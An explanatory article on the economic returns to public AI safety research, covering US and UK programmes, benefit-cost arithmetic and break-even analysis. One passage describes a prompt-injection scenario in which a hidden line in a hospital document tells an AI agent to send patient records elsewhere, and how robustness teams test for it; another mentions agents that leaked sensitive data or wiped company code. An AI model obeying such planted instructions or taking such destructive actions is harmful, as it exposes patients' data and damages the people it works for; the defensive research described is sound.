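# Economic returns to publicly funded AI safety research and who captures them

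## What public AI safety research is and what a return on it means

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety research is meant to make AI systems behave as intended, resist misuse and attack, and be open to inspection and testing. Companies that build AI do some of it, and philanthropists fund some. Governments have also become involved more recently. The United States opened an AI Safety Institute in 2023, and American and British agencies now run grant programmes for universities, non-profits and companies.

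Economists have long asked what the public gets back from the research it pays for, and who ends up with the gains. These questions are hard to answer for AI safety because the product is often a harm that never happens, which nobody can count directly. The results also tend to reach the public through a few private companies, so it is easy to confuse a gain to the public with a gain to those companies. No one has yet measured the realised return of a public AI safety programme. Current estimates rely on measured returns from other fields, models, or illustrative arithmetic, which shows only how the terms fit together.

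### What the research consists of

In *AI Forge* (2026), DARPA, the US military's agency for high-risk research, names three areas of AI safety research as its priorities: interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. Interpretability research tries to make the behaviour and decisions of AI systems understandable to people. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is working on a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that a person can follow the reasoning. The project was one of the first to receive a grant from a new British fund, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

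Robustness researchers study whether a system keeps working as intended when somebody attacks it. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to sort its documents, and an attacker hides a line in one of them telling the agent to send patient records elsewhere. A robustness team would write many such documents, count how often the agent follows the hidden instructions, and build a detector for them. Researchers in the related field of control look for verifiable evidence that a model stays within the bounds people set for it.

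Evaluation is the testing of finished systems, and developing methods for it is a research problem. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to test AI agents, gave the Associated Press an example (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). Older tests of an agent that books flights checked only whether it booked the right one. An evaluator who reads every step the agent took may find a serious mistake even when the final booking is correct.

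Safety research is hard to separate from other AI research because it can also make AI more capable. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a March 2025 paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere, calls this entanglement and treats it as an obstacle to sharing safety results between rival states. Entanglement also makes it hard to account for what safety funding buys. The British fund, for example, supports a Stanford project on making the training of AI models more predictable. The Stanford team will also test whether its method makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, the grant will have paid partly for safety and partly for a better product, with no accounts separating the two.

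### The public programmes

AI Forge, which DARPA and the National Science Foundation launched in June 2026, pays universities to do the research. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, helped to choose the problems, together with chief AI officers from more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies. The programme is to give university researchers computing and models of the kind that frontier developers use, according to DARPA (2026). DARPA's notice to universities, *AI Forge Program* (2026), says that a project lasts up to a year and costs between $750,000 and $3 million or more. DARPA plans to make several awards a year and expects participants to share the intellectual property. The notice gives no total budget, but five awards a year, for example, would cost between $3.75 million and $15 million or more. The programme's portal,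 GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, now lists a fourth research priority, assurance, which includes checking scientific results from AI systems that exceed human expertise.

The US government's testing centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants a larger centre, puts the operating budget at $15 million because it counts half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. That loan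 covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026, so $10 million is the better guide to the centre's regular funding.

There is disagreement about how much funding the centre should get. The Institute for Progress estimates that a minimal version would cost $26 million a year, and that one able to do everything the White House's AI Action Plan assigns to it would cost $84 million. The White House asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027. A bill in the House of Representatives would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, expects the real need to be close to $100 million. The $84 million figure is an estimate of the cost of the assigned work rather than its value. It is based on staff numbers, at about $350,000 per technical expert including overheads, plus computing and contracts.

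Britain's counterpart, the AI Security Institute, is much larger. The Associated Press puts the American centre's budget at about an eighth of the British one, while *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, in the AI policy publication Transformer, puts British funding at almost six times the American. The two outlets most likely started from different American figures, since eight times $10 million is $80 million and six times $15 million is $90 million.

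The British institute also leads the Alignment Project, a grant fund for research on making AI systems follow human intent and stay under human control. It opened in July 2025 with £15 million and grew to £27 million, which went to 60 projects chosen from more than 800 applications. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Recipients include LawZero, the Stanford team, and economists at Yale and MIT who study the rules and incentives around AI systems. The fund is only partly public. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and the coalition includes Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several philanthropic funders alongside the British, Canadian and Australian governments. The institute promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

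The biggest single British commitment is £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government set up to back risky research. The original plan was to build AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety and test them in fields such as energy grids and clinical trials. Oxford researchers led two of the nine teams on that part of the programme, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the agency later changed the plan because frontier AI had advanced faster than it had projected. It cancelled an £18 million award for machine-learning research and turned to open-source tools that AI agents can use to write software together with a machine-checked proof that the software is correct. It now plans to apply these tools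 to cybersecurity. A 2026 call, advertised in Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offered teams £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build such software, and funding for a separate team to attack what they build.

A smaller British scheme pays for research on protecting the systems around AI, such as financial markets and healthcare. The UK AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* puts the 20 seed grants at up to £200,000 each, for a total of at most £4 million.

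### How much money this is

The three British grant programmes add up to £90 million, or about $117 million at an assumed rate of $1.30 to the pound. One year of funding for the American and British testing institutes adds between $90 million and $105 million. The total of roughly $215 million is a high estimate, because the grants run over several years and some money may be counted twice, since ARIA and the AI Security Institute both support the Alignment Project. AI Forge would add little unless it is far larger than its notice suggests.

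Private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. That is about five hundred times the sum above. The $109 billion figure does not show how much companies spend on safety, since it covers AI of every kind and CSIS describes private money as going mainly to late-stage research and commercial products.

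The total for public spending depends more on how safety is defined than on any disputed figure for a single budget. Excluding ARIA's programme on the grounds that it is now cybersecurity research cuts the British grant total from £90 million to £31 million. Classifying routine model testing as a government service rather than research removes both institutes. A broader definition would raise the total. CSIS counts about $3.3 billion of US federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025, about fifteen times the total above, but only an unknown part of it concerns safety. The $5 billion federal commitment to the Genesis Mission is larger still, and MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* describes the mission as an effort to apply AI to scientific problems. A government can therefore truthfully announce billions for AI research while spending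 tens of millions on making AI safe, so any claimed return on "public AI safety research" needs to list the programmes it covers.

### What a return is

To illustrate the economic terms, suppose a government pays a university $2 million to build the detector for hidden instructions described above. Two years later, a frontier developer uses it in a safer document agent, which it sells to twenty hospital groups. Each group pays $120,000 for a service worth $200,000 to it. Supplying the service costs the developer $50,000 per customer, including a $15,000 licence fee to the university. Fewer patient records leak, which is worth $1.2 million to people who never bought or used the agent.

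| Who gains | How | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital groups | $200,000 of value less the $120,000 price, 20 times | $1.6 million |
| Frontier developer | $120,000 price less $50,000 cost, 20 times | $1.4 million |
| University | $15,000 licence fee, 20 times | $0.3 million |
| Bystanders | fewer leaked records | $1.2 million |
| Total | | $4.5 million |

The first two rows show *surplus*. A buyer's surplus is what the good is worth to the buyer minus its price, and a seller's surplus is the price minus the cost of supply. The developer's revenue from these sales is $2.4 million, but counting all of it as gain would overstate the gain by $1 million, the cost of supply.

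The *social return* compares all the gains, whoever receives them, with the cost, here $4.5 million against $2 million. The *private return* is the gain to the organisation that did or paid for the research, here the university's $0.3 million. The other $4.2 million is *spillover*, gain that reaches people or firms who did not pay for the research. If the developer had built the detector itself, it would have saved the licence fees and earned $1.7 million after two years, for $2 million spent at the start. A sensible company would turn that down, even though the total gain would have been more than twice the cost. CSIS argues more generally that spillovers lead firms to invest less in research than would be best for society, and names interpretability, cybersecurity and privacy as fields where this happens.

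Spillovers are largest when research produces a *public good*, which one person can use without leaving less for others and from which it is hard to exclude anyone. A published method for detecting hidden instructions is an example. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish public goods from club goods, such as academic journals, which many people can use at once but to which an owner can restrict access. They observe that the inputs to safety research, such as computing, money and skilled people, are scarce and easy to withhold, while the resulting knowledge is often a public good. They argue that markets may therefore supply too little safety, because a company bears the whole cost of its precautions but cannot capture the whole benefit. Their paper is conceptual and does not measure the size of the shortfall.

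Whether a result is a public good also depends on whether its owner publishes it. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration stopped the American testing centre from publishing its assessments of AI models. Unpublished assessments may still improve officials' decisions, but other researchers, firms and governments cannot use them.

Money that arrives later is worth less than money today, so economists use a yearly discount rate to convert future gains into a *present value*. At 6 per cent, $4.5 million in two years is worth 4.5 / 1.06², or about $4 million, now. The *benefit-cost ratio* is the present value of the benefits divided by the present value of the costs. With benefits of $4 million and costs of $2 million, it is 2. The *internal rate of return* is the yearly discount rate at which the two present values are equal. Solving 4.5 / (1 + r)² = 2 gives r = 0.5, or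 50 per cent a year.

A benefit-cost ratio of 2 and an internal rate of return of 50 per cent thus describe the same project, though the second sounds far more impressive. Delay also affects them differently. If the $4.5 million came after ten years instead of two, the rate of return would fall to about 8 per cent and the ratio to about 1.3. Safety research aimed at AI systems that do not exist yet will therefore look poor when judged by its rate of return, almost regardless of its worth.

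Both figures are averages over money already spent. A government deciding whether to enlarge a programme needs the *marginal return*, the return on the next dollar. Suppose it has funded five projects like the detector, and the best remaining project would cost $2 million and yield $2.25 million after two years. That sixth project would have a benefit-cost ratio of 1 and barely pay for itself, but the average over all six would still be 1.8. Heavy demand for grants does not show that the marginal return is high. Responding to DARPA's AI Forge notice committed a university to nothing, though DARPA takes the nearly 130 university responses as proof of urgent demand. The Alignment Project's 800 applications are somewhat better evidence, since reviewers judged 101 of them worth a full proposal and funded 60, but nobody knows what the other 41 would have returned.

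The Institute for Progress makes both kinds of claim about the American centre. It says the staff working on tests for hidden backdoors and robustness could grow much further before returns diminish. This is a claim about the marginal return, and the institute gives no measurement to support it. It also calls $84 million a year an exceptional return on investment because one F-35 fighter jet costs about as much, but this compares two prices and leaves out the benefits.

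The last term is *additionality*, the share of publicly funded research that would not have been done without the public money. Suppose a company had planned to spend $0.8 million on part of the detector but dropped the plan because of the grant. Additionality is then 60 per cent. If the gains are proportional to the spending, the grant caused $2.7 million of them instead of $4.5 million, and the benefit-cost ratio on the government's $2 million falls from 2 to 1.2. The company still gains from the grant, even where the grant didn't change the research, because it can spend its $0.8 million on something else.

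### Who can gain

Frontier developers can gain from public safety research through lower testing costs, products that cautious customers will buy, and better standing with government. DARPA advertises AI Forge to them as a way to gain credibility in national security and to draw on the best university researchers. Firms that deploy AI, like the hospital groups in the example, gain if the system fails less often and the developer does not raise its price by the full value of the improvement. Users gain on the same condition. Bystanders gain without buying anything when their records do not leak or their power supply does not fail. They are the easiest group to leave out of a calculation because they do not appear in sales figures.

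Researchers and suppliers of computing receive most of a grant directly, but these payments are the cost of the research and should not be counted in full as a benefit to them. If a scientist would have taken a job for $150,000 and earns $180,000, only the extra $30,000 counts as a benefit. Some organisations have several roles. Amazon Web Services, for example, sells cloud computing and helps to fund the Alignment Project, which offers cloud computing to its grantees.

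Taxpayers fund the research up front and benefit later as users, as bystanders, and through government agencies. They may also recover some money through tax. If the developer's whole $1.4 million surplus were taxable profit, the US federal rate of 21 per cent would return about $0.3 million to the Treasury. That would transfer part of the gain from the developer to taxpayers without adding to the $4.5 million.

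Other countries can benefit without paying, so a project can be worth more than its cost to the world but less than its cost to the country that funds it. The project in the example is worth twice its cost to the world. If the university and the developer are American, and half of the hospitals and half of the bystanders are abroad, gains inside the United States are $3.1 million, for a benefit-cost ratio of about 1.4. If the British government instead pays a British university for the same detector, with the developer still American and half of the hospitals and bystanders outside Britain, British gains are $1.7 million and the ratio is about 0.8.

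In practice, too, British taxpayers have paid for safety research that benefited American companies and their customers everywhere. According to Transformer, the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with recent models list multiple vulnerabilities that the British institute had found. The UK government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the Alignment Project's first grants went to teams in eight countries. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors who gain enough from a public good to provide it whether or not others contribute. On the table's invented numbers, the United States would be such an actor and Britain would not, unless it also valued something the table omits, such as influence over how American companies build their models.

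## What public research in general has returned

The example of the detector for hidden instructions used invented figures. For real ones, an evaluator has to look to older research that has had time to produce returns. Some economists compare a whole economy's growth with its spending on innovation. Others look for times when a research agency's budget changed for reasons unrelated to the research, and trace what happened afterwards.

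### A starting figure from economic growth

In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, Jones and Summers (2022) calculate the return on innovation across the whole economy. Total spending on innovation includes failed and duplicated projects, and total growth includes spillovers, whichever firm or industry receives them. Case studies compare what a single technology cost to develop with what it brought in. Jones and Summers point out that people rarely write them about failures, so case studies may overstate the typical return.

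Jones and Summers compare the current economy with one in which all innovation stops today, so income per person stops growing. Suppose income per person is $100 and grows by 1.8 per cent a year, and the discount rate is 5 per cent. The present value of an income that grows forever is this year's income divided by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate, here 100 / (0.05 − 0.018), or $3,125. Without growth it is 100 / 0.05, or $2,000, so innovation adds $1,125. If innovation costs 6.5 per cent of income every year, the present value of the cost is 6.5 per cent of $3,125, or about $203. The benefit-cost ratio is $1,125 / $203, or about 5.5.

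In general, with *g* for the growth rate, *s* for the share of GDP spent on innovation and *r* for the interest rate, each dollar of current income brings a benefit of g / (r × (r − g)) at a cost of s / (r − g). The term r − g cancels, which leaves:

benefit-cost ratio = g / (s × r)

One year's innovation costs *s* and makes the country richer by *g* in every later year. At a discount rate of *r*, that permanent gain is worth *g* / *r* today.

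The inputs above are US averages since the 1950s, plus a standard interest rate, and come from the economist Matt Clancy's *Frequently Asked Questions About US Government Funding for R&D*. He calculates the return as 1.8% / (6.5% × 5%), or about $5.50 per dollar. The 6.5% is research and development (R&D), at 2.5% of GDP, plus net private investment, at 4%. He includes the investment because a new chip design doesn't raise output until someone builds a factory to make the chip. The $5.50 is therefore the return on a dollar of which about 38 cents went to research and 62 cents to the equipment that put it to use, although Clancy quotes it as a return on R&D.

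The result is sensitive to each input. The table changes one at a time and is illustrative arithmetic.

| Change to Clancy's inputs | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| None | $5.50 |
| Count only R&D as the cost | $14.40 |
| Discount at 3.5 per cent | $7.90 |
| Discount at 7 per cent | $4.00 |
| Assume that half of growth needs no spending on innovation | $2.80 |

The two discount rates are the ends of the range that Jones and Summers report for governments. The last row concerns the assumption that is hardest to check, that all growth comes from innovation somebody paid for. Growth can also come from workers getting better at their jobs with practice and from ideas that nobody spent money to find. Jones and Summers reply that most such ideas still take money to implement, but they concede that the share that takes none is hard to assess.

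The formula also treats the gains as immediate. Jones and Summers estimate that R&D takes about six and a half years on average to pay off, and basic research around 20. When only R&D is counted as a cost, their inputs give a ratio of 13.3, which a delay of six and a half years lowers to 9.6. Clancy does not adjust for delay because most of his costs are for equipment, which firms buy shortly before it pays off. Using averages over the preceding 15 years, he finds that the ratio has fallen from a peak of nearly 8 in 1998 to about 4.25 now, because growth has slowed.

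Clancy doubles his $5.50 to $11 to account for benefits that GDP leaves out, the largest of which is longer life. He cites Nordhaus (2005), who estimated that health gains over the twentieth century were worth 59 to 126 per cent as much as income gains. Clancy uses the upper part of that range because GDP also misses benefits other than health. His doubling is a judgement about research as a whole, and Jones and Summers put medical and health research at about 30 per cent of American R&D. An evaluator therefore has no good reason to double the return on a non-medical programme automatically.

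### From the average to the next dollar

Clancy notes in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that the formula covers public and private research together. The formula also gives an average return rather than a marginal one, which should be lower if funders choose the best projects first.

How far the marginal return to research falls below the average depends on how well funders can tell good projects from bad ones. Jones and Summers cite a study of a prominent venture capital firm in which partners' initial scores for investments barely predicted the eventual returns. If research funders are no better at ranking projects, the next project they fund may be nearly as good as the average one. When Jones and Summers allow for diminishing returns in a growth model, the marginal return is between 28 and 86 per cent of the average, depending on how much current discoveries help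 or hinder later ones.

Clancy estimates from studies of actual programmes that an extra dollar of US government R&D returns $2 to $5 through economic growth. The bottom of his range comes from medical research. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2019) studied grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of such research. Quirks in the NIH's rules for ranking applications gave some research areas more money for reasons unrelated to their promise. The researchers used these differences to estimate how much private drug development the additional grants caused. According to Clancy, an extra dollar of NIH funding led to roughly $2 to $3 in additional sales of new drugs.

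Clancy considers this an underestimate because it leaves out drugs without patents and everything outside the pharmaceutical industry. But calculating surplus from sales requires subtracting the cost of developing, making and selling the drugs, as with the developer's cost of supply in the detector example. It also requires adding the amount by which many patients would value a drug above its price. The $2 to $3 therefore shows that public grants led to products people bought, but the social return could be higher or lower.

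The top of Clancy's range comes from a study of an unexpected budget increase that the NIH received as part of the US government's stimulus after the 2008 financial crisis. Park, Lee and Kim (2015) compared the research this money paid for with research funded from the normal budget. The publication results of the additional projects were between 7 and 43 per cent worse, depending on the measure. Clancy reduces his average of $5.50 by these percentages and gets $3.14 to $5.12. This step assumes that a project with 20 per cent worse publications is worth 20 per cent less to the economy, which nobody has shown. Laboratories may also spend an unexpected increase less well than a planned one, in which case the study understates the marginal return in normal times.

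Clancy's range also draws on studies of grants to small businesses, which suggest returns of $2.50 to $5. The range combines evidence from drug sales, patent values and an adjusted national average. It is a reasonable summary of scattered evidence, but it has no statistical margin of error, and the true figure may well lie outside it.

Changes in whole agencies' budgets allow researchers to study effects across the economy. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) collected every appropriation since the Second World War for R&D at five US agencies: the Departments of Defense and Energy, NASA, the NIH and the National Science Foundation. Congress may raise research budgets when the economy is already changing, which would make it hard to tell cause from effect. They therefore examined the history behind each major budget change and used statistical controls to try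 to isolate changes that were largely unexpected and had no other link to productivity. They then tracked quarterly productivity from 1948 to 2021.

The December 2025 version of Fieldhouse and Mertens's "The Returns to Government R&D" estimates that non-defence funding that adds 1 per cent to the government's stock of R&D eventually raises business productivity by about 0.2 per cent. The effect becomes clear only after 8 to 15 years. The paper attributes at least a fifth of US business productivity growth since the Second World War to non-defence government R&D. It finds little evidence that defence research produces lasting gains within 15 years.

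The study's main weakness is its dependence on NASA. Changes in NASA's budget supply most of the variation in funding that it uses, although NASA accounted for only about 13 per cent of non-defence R&D spending in 2024, according to *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D* (Campbell, Nelson and colleagues, 2026), a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) working paper. Fieldhouse and Mertens obtain similar but less precise results without NASA. The effect of space research in the 1960s may be a poor guide to the effect of medical or computing research today.

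Arnaud Dyèvre (2024) reached a similar conclusion from data on individual firms. According to Fieldhouse and Mertens, he matched the accounts of American companies to patents and looked for differences in their exposure to public research that the companies had not caused. These differences came from changes in government funding, which affect firms differently depending on the technologies they use, and from chance in whether a patent application went to a more or less lenient examiner. Clancy reports that Dyèvre found a 1 per cent increase in government R&D spending was associated with 0.025 per cent higher productivity after five years.

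On Clancy's figures for 2022, 1 per cent of federal R&D was $1.6 billion, and 0.025 per cent of GDP was about $6.5 billion a year. That looks like a large return, but calculating a benefit-cost ratio requires knowing how long the gain lasts and whether the extra money has to continue every year. Dyèvre's accounts data also come from a database that, according to Jones and Summers, focuses on mature firms in mature industries. He needs a model to extend his results from these firms to the national economy, and he uses it to attribute about a third of the post-war slowdown in American productivity growth to the decline in government R&D.

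### Rates of return and benefit-cost ratios

Fieldhouse and Mertens report a return of 140 to 210 per cent on non-defence government R&D. This is the additional output that a dollar of accumulated research produces in a year, not a total return of $1.40 to $2.10 per dollar spent or an internal rate of return.

Their published figures allow a rough calculation of the return. After removing the effect of new schools and roads, which state and local governments tend to build at the same time, they estimate that a 1 per cent larger stock of non-defence research raises output by about 0.06 per cent. That stock is worth 3.9 per cent of GDP on average. So for every $100 of GDP, an additional 3.9 cents of research capital raises annual output by about 6 cents, a return of about 154 per cent (6 / 3.9).

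To turn this into a benefit-cost ratio, an evaluator also needs to know when the gains begin, how quickly they fade and what discount rate to use. Suppose a government spends $1 on research that adds nothing to output for eight years, $1.54 in the ninth year, and 16 per cent less each year after that. Sixteen per cent is the standard depreciation rate for R&D in the US national accounts. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the benefits have a present value of about $5. The project's internal rate of return is about 20 per cent a year.

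One hypothetical project can therefore have a yearly return of 154 per cent, an internal rate of return of 20 per cent and a benefit-cost ratio of 5. Readers cannot tell from the numbers alone whether the 154 per cent is more favourable than Clancy's $2 to $5. Delay also lowers the internal rate of return more than the ratio, as it did in the detector example. Jones and Summers show that, when R&D is the only cost, a 20-year delay cuts the benefit-cost ratio from 13.3 to 4.9 and the internal rate of return from 67 to 11 per cent.

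### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Recent proposals to cut American research budgets have led to several new estimates of the returns to public research. The most useful come from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). Its *Preliminary Analysis of How Federal Investment in Nondefense Research and Development* (2025) projected that if the government spent an extra $30 billion a year on non-defence R&D for ten years, and cut other spending to pay for it, GDP would be 0.1 per cent higher than otherwise in 2035 and 0.8 per cent higher in 2055.

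A year later, Campbell and colleagues updated the analysis and estimated that each federal dollar adds $3.57 to the present value of GDP over 30 years if the government borrows the money, and $3.82 if it cuts other spending. Over the first ten years, the gain is less than 50 cents. These figures are the average of two models. One treats research as a stock of capital that raises productivity and slowly becomes obsolete. The other divides the spending into labour (54 per cent) and everything else (46 per cent), and estimates what additional researchers and equipment contribute.

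The CBO figures fall inside Clancy's range but only weakly confirm it, because both models rely heavily on Fieldhouse and Mertens, whose work Clancy also uses. The CBO figures also compare GDP with federal money alone. Campbell and colleagues estimate that each additional federal dollar draws in 25 cents of research spending from companies and state and local governments. If that money arrives at the same time and is also counted as a cost, the gain falls to between $2.90 and $3.10 per dollar of research. Some of the additional GDP may also come from private investment in plant and equipment, which has its own cost.

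Other recent studies find that public research raises productivity, but their estimates differ in size. In Campbell and colleagues' like-for-like comparison of three of them, the effects were largest in Antolin-Diaz and Surico (2025), smaller and later in Fieldhouse and Mertens, and smallest in Gazzani and colleagues (2025). Gazzani and colleagues count only research that led to patents, which may explain part of the gap.

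Advocates and researchers have also applied existing estimates to particular policies. *How Reducing Federal R&D Reduces GDP Growth* (2025), by ITIF, a Washington think tank that studies technology policy, estimates that a 20 per cent cut in federal R&D would reduce GDP by between $717 billion and nearly $1.5 trillion. It also notes that published estimates of the social rate of return range from 30 to 100 per cent. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025) estimates that fully funding the research provisions of the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law to support the semiconductor industry and science, would raise productivity by 0.2 to 0.4 per cent after seven years or more. At the peak, the additional output in a single year would exceed the provisions' total cost over a decade. Both papers' results come from models, which show how large the effects would be if the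 earlier estimates are right but do not test those estimates.

### What the estimates leave out

The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, held a workshop in February 2026 on how to measure the return on public research. *Estimating the U.S. Government's Return-on-Investment on Scientific Research & Development* (Mohsin, 2026) sets out the resulting research agenda and identifies three gaps in the literature.

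Researchers have mainly studied financial returns, patents, publications and a few measures of health. They rarely measure other social benefits, environmental effects, or how the gains are distributed. Mohsin concludes that the literature understates what public research produces. That is plausible, but the literature could also overstate the benefits, since research may do harm that patent counts don't show. The agenda lists both unintended harms and harm avoidance among the outcomes that evaluators should measure.

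The literature is also weak on what would have happened without the funding. Mohsin calls this perhaps the hardest question on the agenda, and thinks it may have no answer for basic science. One practical method is to compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. Agencies seldom track the people they turn down, though Mohsin considers such tracking feasible. The Alignment Project, for example, could follow the 41 full proposals it did not fund and see which went ahead with other money. With so few proposals the results would be imprecise, but they would be the first direct evidence from a public AI safety fund on whether its grants led to work that would not otherwise have happened.

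The people who produce this evidence have little contact with those who need it. Mohsin observes that programme managers, budget officials and members of Congress have different deadlines and tolerate different amounts of uncertainty. Research designed without them tends to reach only people already interested in it. This matters for AI safety because a budget official may see only the most impressive number, without the assumptions behind it. Mohsin warns that estimates are sensitive to modelling choices and easy to use selectively.

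### Applying the figures to AI safety research

Past returns suggest that public research will, on average, return several times its cost, even counting failed projects. For a safety project that also makes AI more productive, Clancy's $2 to $5 is a reasonable first guess at the return from the added productivity. The Stanford project on more predictable training may be one such project. But safety research is mainly meant to prevent harm, and these figures are of very little help in estimating that benefit.

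Jones and Summers assume in their comparison that income stays level when innovation stops. Safety research, however, is partly insurance against a fall in income, or against losses that income doesn't measure. When a hospital avoids a leak of patient records, GDP may not rise, and may even be slightly lower, because the fees of the lawyers and security consultants who deal with a leak count towards GDP. The CBO makes a similar point in its letter about its own estimates, which cover some projects that were meant to improve health or lengthen lives, not to raise output.

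Productivity can be a poor measure of research meant to protect people. Few people would call defence research worthless, since its purpose is security, but Fieldhouse and Mertens find no clear productivity gain from it. They suggest that secrecy may limit the spillovers, or that the gains may take more than 15 years to appear. Secrecy could also limit the spillovers from AI safety research, now that the American testing centre no longer publishes its assessments. The CBO's estimates cover only non-defence research, so they may not apply to AI Forge, which a military agency, DARPA, leads.

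General estimates of research returns may also not apply to AI safety because the field is small. Campbell and colleagues think that returns stay roughly constant for increases of up to $30 billion a year, but they mean an increase spread over many fields and agencies. Raising the American testing centre's budget from $10 million to the proposed $84 million would multiply it by more than eight. Clancy doubts that the government could increase its R&D tenfold and still earn a good return, and says there is no good evidence about changes on that scale. That doubt may not apply to a field this small, where many good projects may still lack money, but an evaluator would need evidence from the field itself to show that.

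A small programme's return may also be far from the average. Suppose that one project in a hundred produces all the gains and that nobody can tell in advance which one. A fund with 60 grants, as many as the Alignment Project made, would then have about a 55 per cent chance of producing nothing, even if research of this kind returned $5 per dollar over thousands of projects. A poor result from one round of grants, or a single spectacular success, would therefore be only weak evidence about the field's returns.

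The long delay before public research pays off is also a problem for a field that changes as quickly as AI. In the CBO's analysis, the effects of research on productivity keep growing for about 15 years after the government spends the money. ARIA had to change its Safeguarded AI programme within a few years because AI advanced faster than the agency had projected. If a safety method becomes obsolete when developers change how they build their models, its benefits will fade much faster than those of ordinary research. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a benefit that starts at $1 a year and shrinks by 7 per cent annually, the rate at which Campbell and colleagues assume R&D becomes obsolete, is worth about $8.30 today. If it shrinks by half each year, it is worth about $1.80. Safety research may also start to pay off sooner, because a developer can add a new test or detector to an existing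 product within months. Nobody has measured the delay or the rate of obsolescence for AI safety research.

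## How to put a value on safer AI

Productivity figures are a poor guide to the harm that research prevents, so an evaluator needs another way to value that harm. The main methods are to work out how much harm the research would need to prevent to cover its cost, and to ask what people would pay to avoid the risk. Both leave out the possibility that safety research might lead people to use AI more because they trust it, and that it might make AI more powerful sooner.

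### Why prevented harm is hard to price

An evaluator can count the hospitals that bought a safer document agent, but not the leaks that the agent's detector prevented. The best substitute is to compare leaks at similar hospitals with and without the detector. This method works only for accidents common enough to show up in the data.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) expects AI accidents to become common. He lists agents that leaked sensitive information or wiped a company's code, and AI tools that disrupted online services. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that in complex, tightly connected systems some failures will always combine in ways nobody foresaw. In earlier work with David Frelinger, Jackson used past cyber incidents, industrial accidents and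 natural disasters to sketch AI incidents that would cost from millions of dollars to billions or more. Insurers and statisticians could check these hypothetical costs against actual losses as real incidents accumulate.

Nobody can check the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe in this way. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar disaster was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. Some experts think the risk is far smaller. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent will value a given proportional reduction in it a thousand times as highly as someone who puts it at 0.01 per cent.

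### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis lets an evaluator make progress without settling these disputes. The evaluator calculates how much harm the research would have to prevent to cover its cost, then considers whether that amount is believable, instead of predicting how much it will prevent. An October 2025 RAND report applies this logic to measures against AI risks and examines what must be true for their benefits to justify their costs. A study discussed in Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering* (2026) uses break-even analysis to assess a major national investment in research on trustworthy AI, under a range of assumptions about risks, benefits and costs.

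The calculation needs the cost of the programme, *C*, its additionality, *a*, and the avoidable loss, *L*. The avoidable loss is the harm that would occur without the programme and that better safety could in principle prevent. To break even, the research must reduce that loss by this fraction:

required reduction = C / (a × L)

Suppose a government spends $10 billion on AI safety research, and AI would otherwise cause avoidable losses of $100 billion a year for ten years, or $1,000 billion in total. If none of the research would have happened without this funding, it must cut the losses by 10 / 1,000, or 1 per cent, to cover its cost. If companies would have done half of it anyway, it must cut them by 10 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 2 per cent.

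In these figures, a loss in ten years counts the same as a loss today, and the research is assumed to work immediately. The table relaxes both assumptions. The government still spends the $10 billion at the start, the losses occur at the end of each year, and the discount rate is 5 per cent. All the numbers are illustrative.

| When the research begins to reduce losses | Present value of the losses it can still affect | Required cut if all is additional | Required cut if half is additional |
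|---|---|---|---|
| At once, without discounting | $1,000 billion | 1% | 2% |
| At once | $772 billion | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| After three years | $500 billion | 2% | 4% |
| After eight years | $126 billion | 7.9% | 15.9% |

Fieldhouse and Mertens found a clear effect of public research on productivity only after eight years or more. To break even with an eight-year delay, the programme would need to be about six times as effective as one that worked immediately. With a delay of more than ten years, it could not break even over this period, though a fair assessment of slow research would also count losses after the tenth year.

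The size of the loss matters more than the delay. Losses of $100 billion a year would take a hundred AI incidents in the United States every year, each costing $1 billion. If losses were only $1 billion a year, the programme would have to prevent all of them to match its cost before discounting, and it could not recover that cost if half the research would have happened without public funding.

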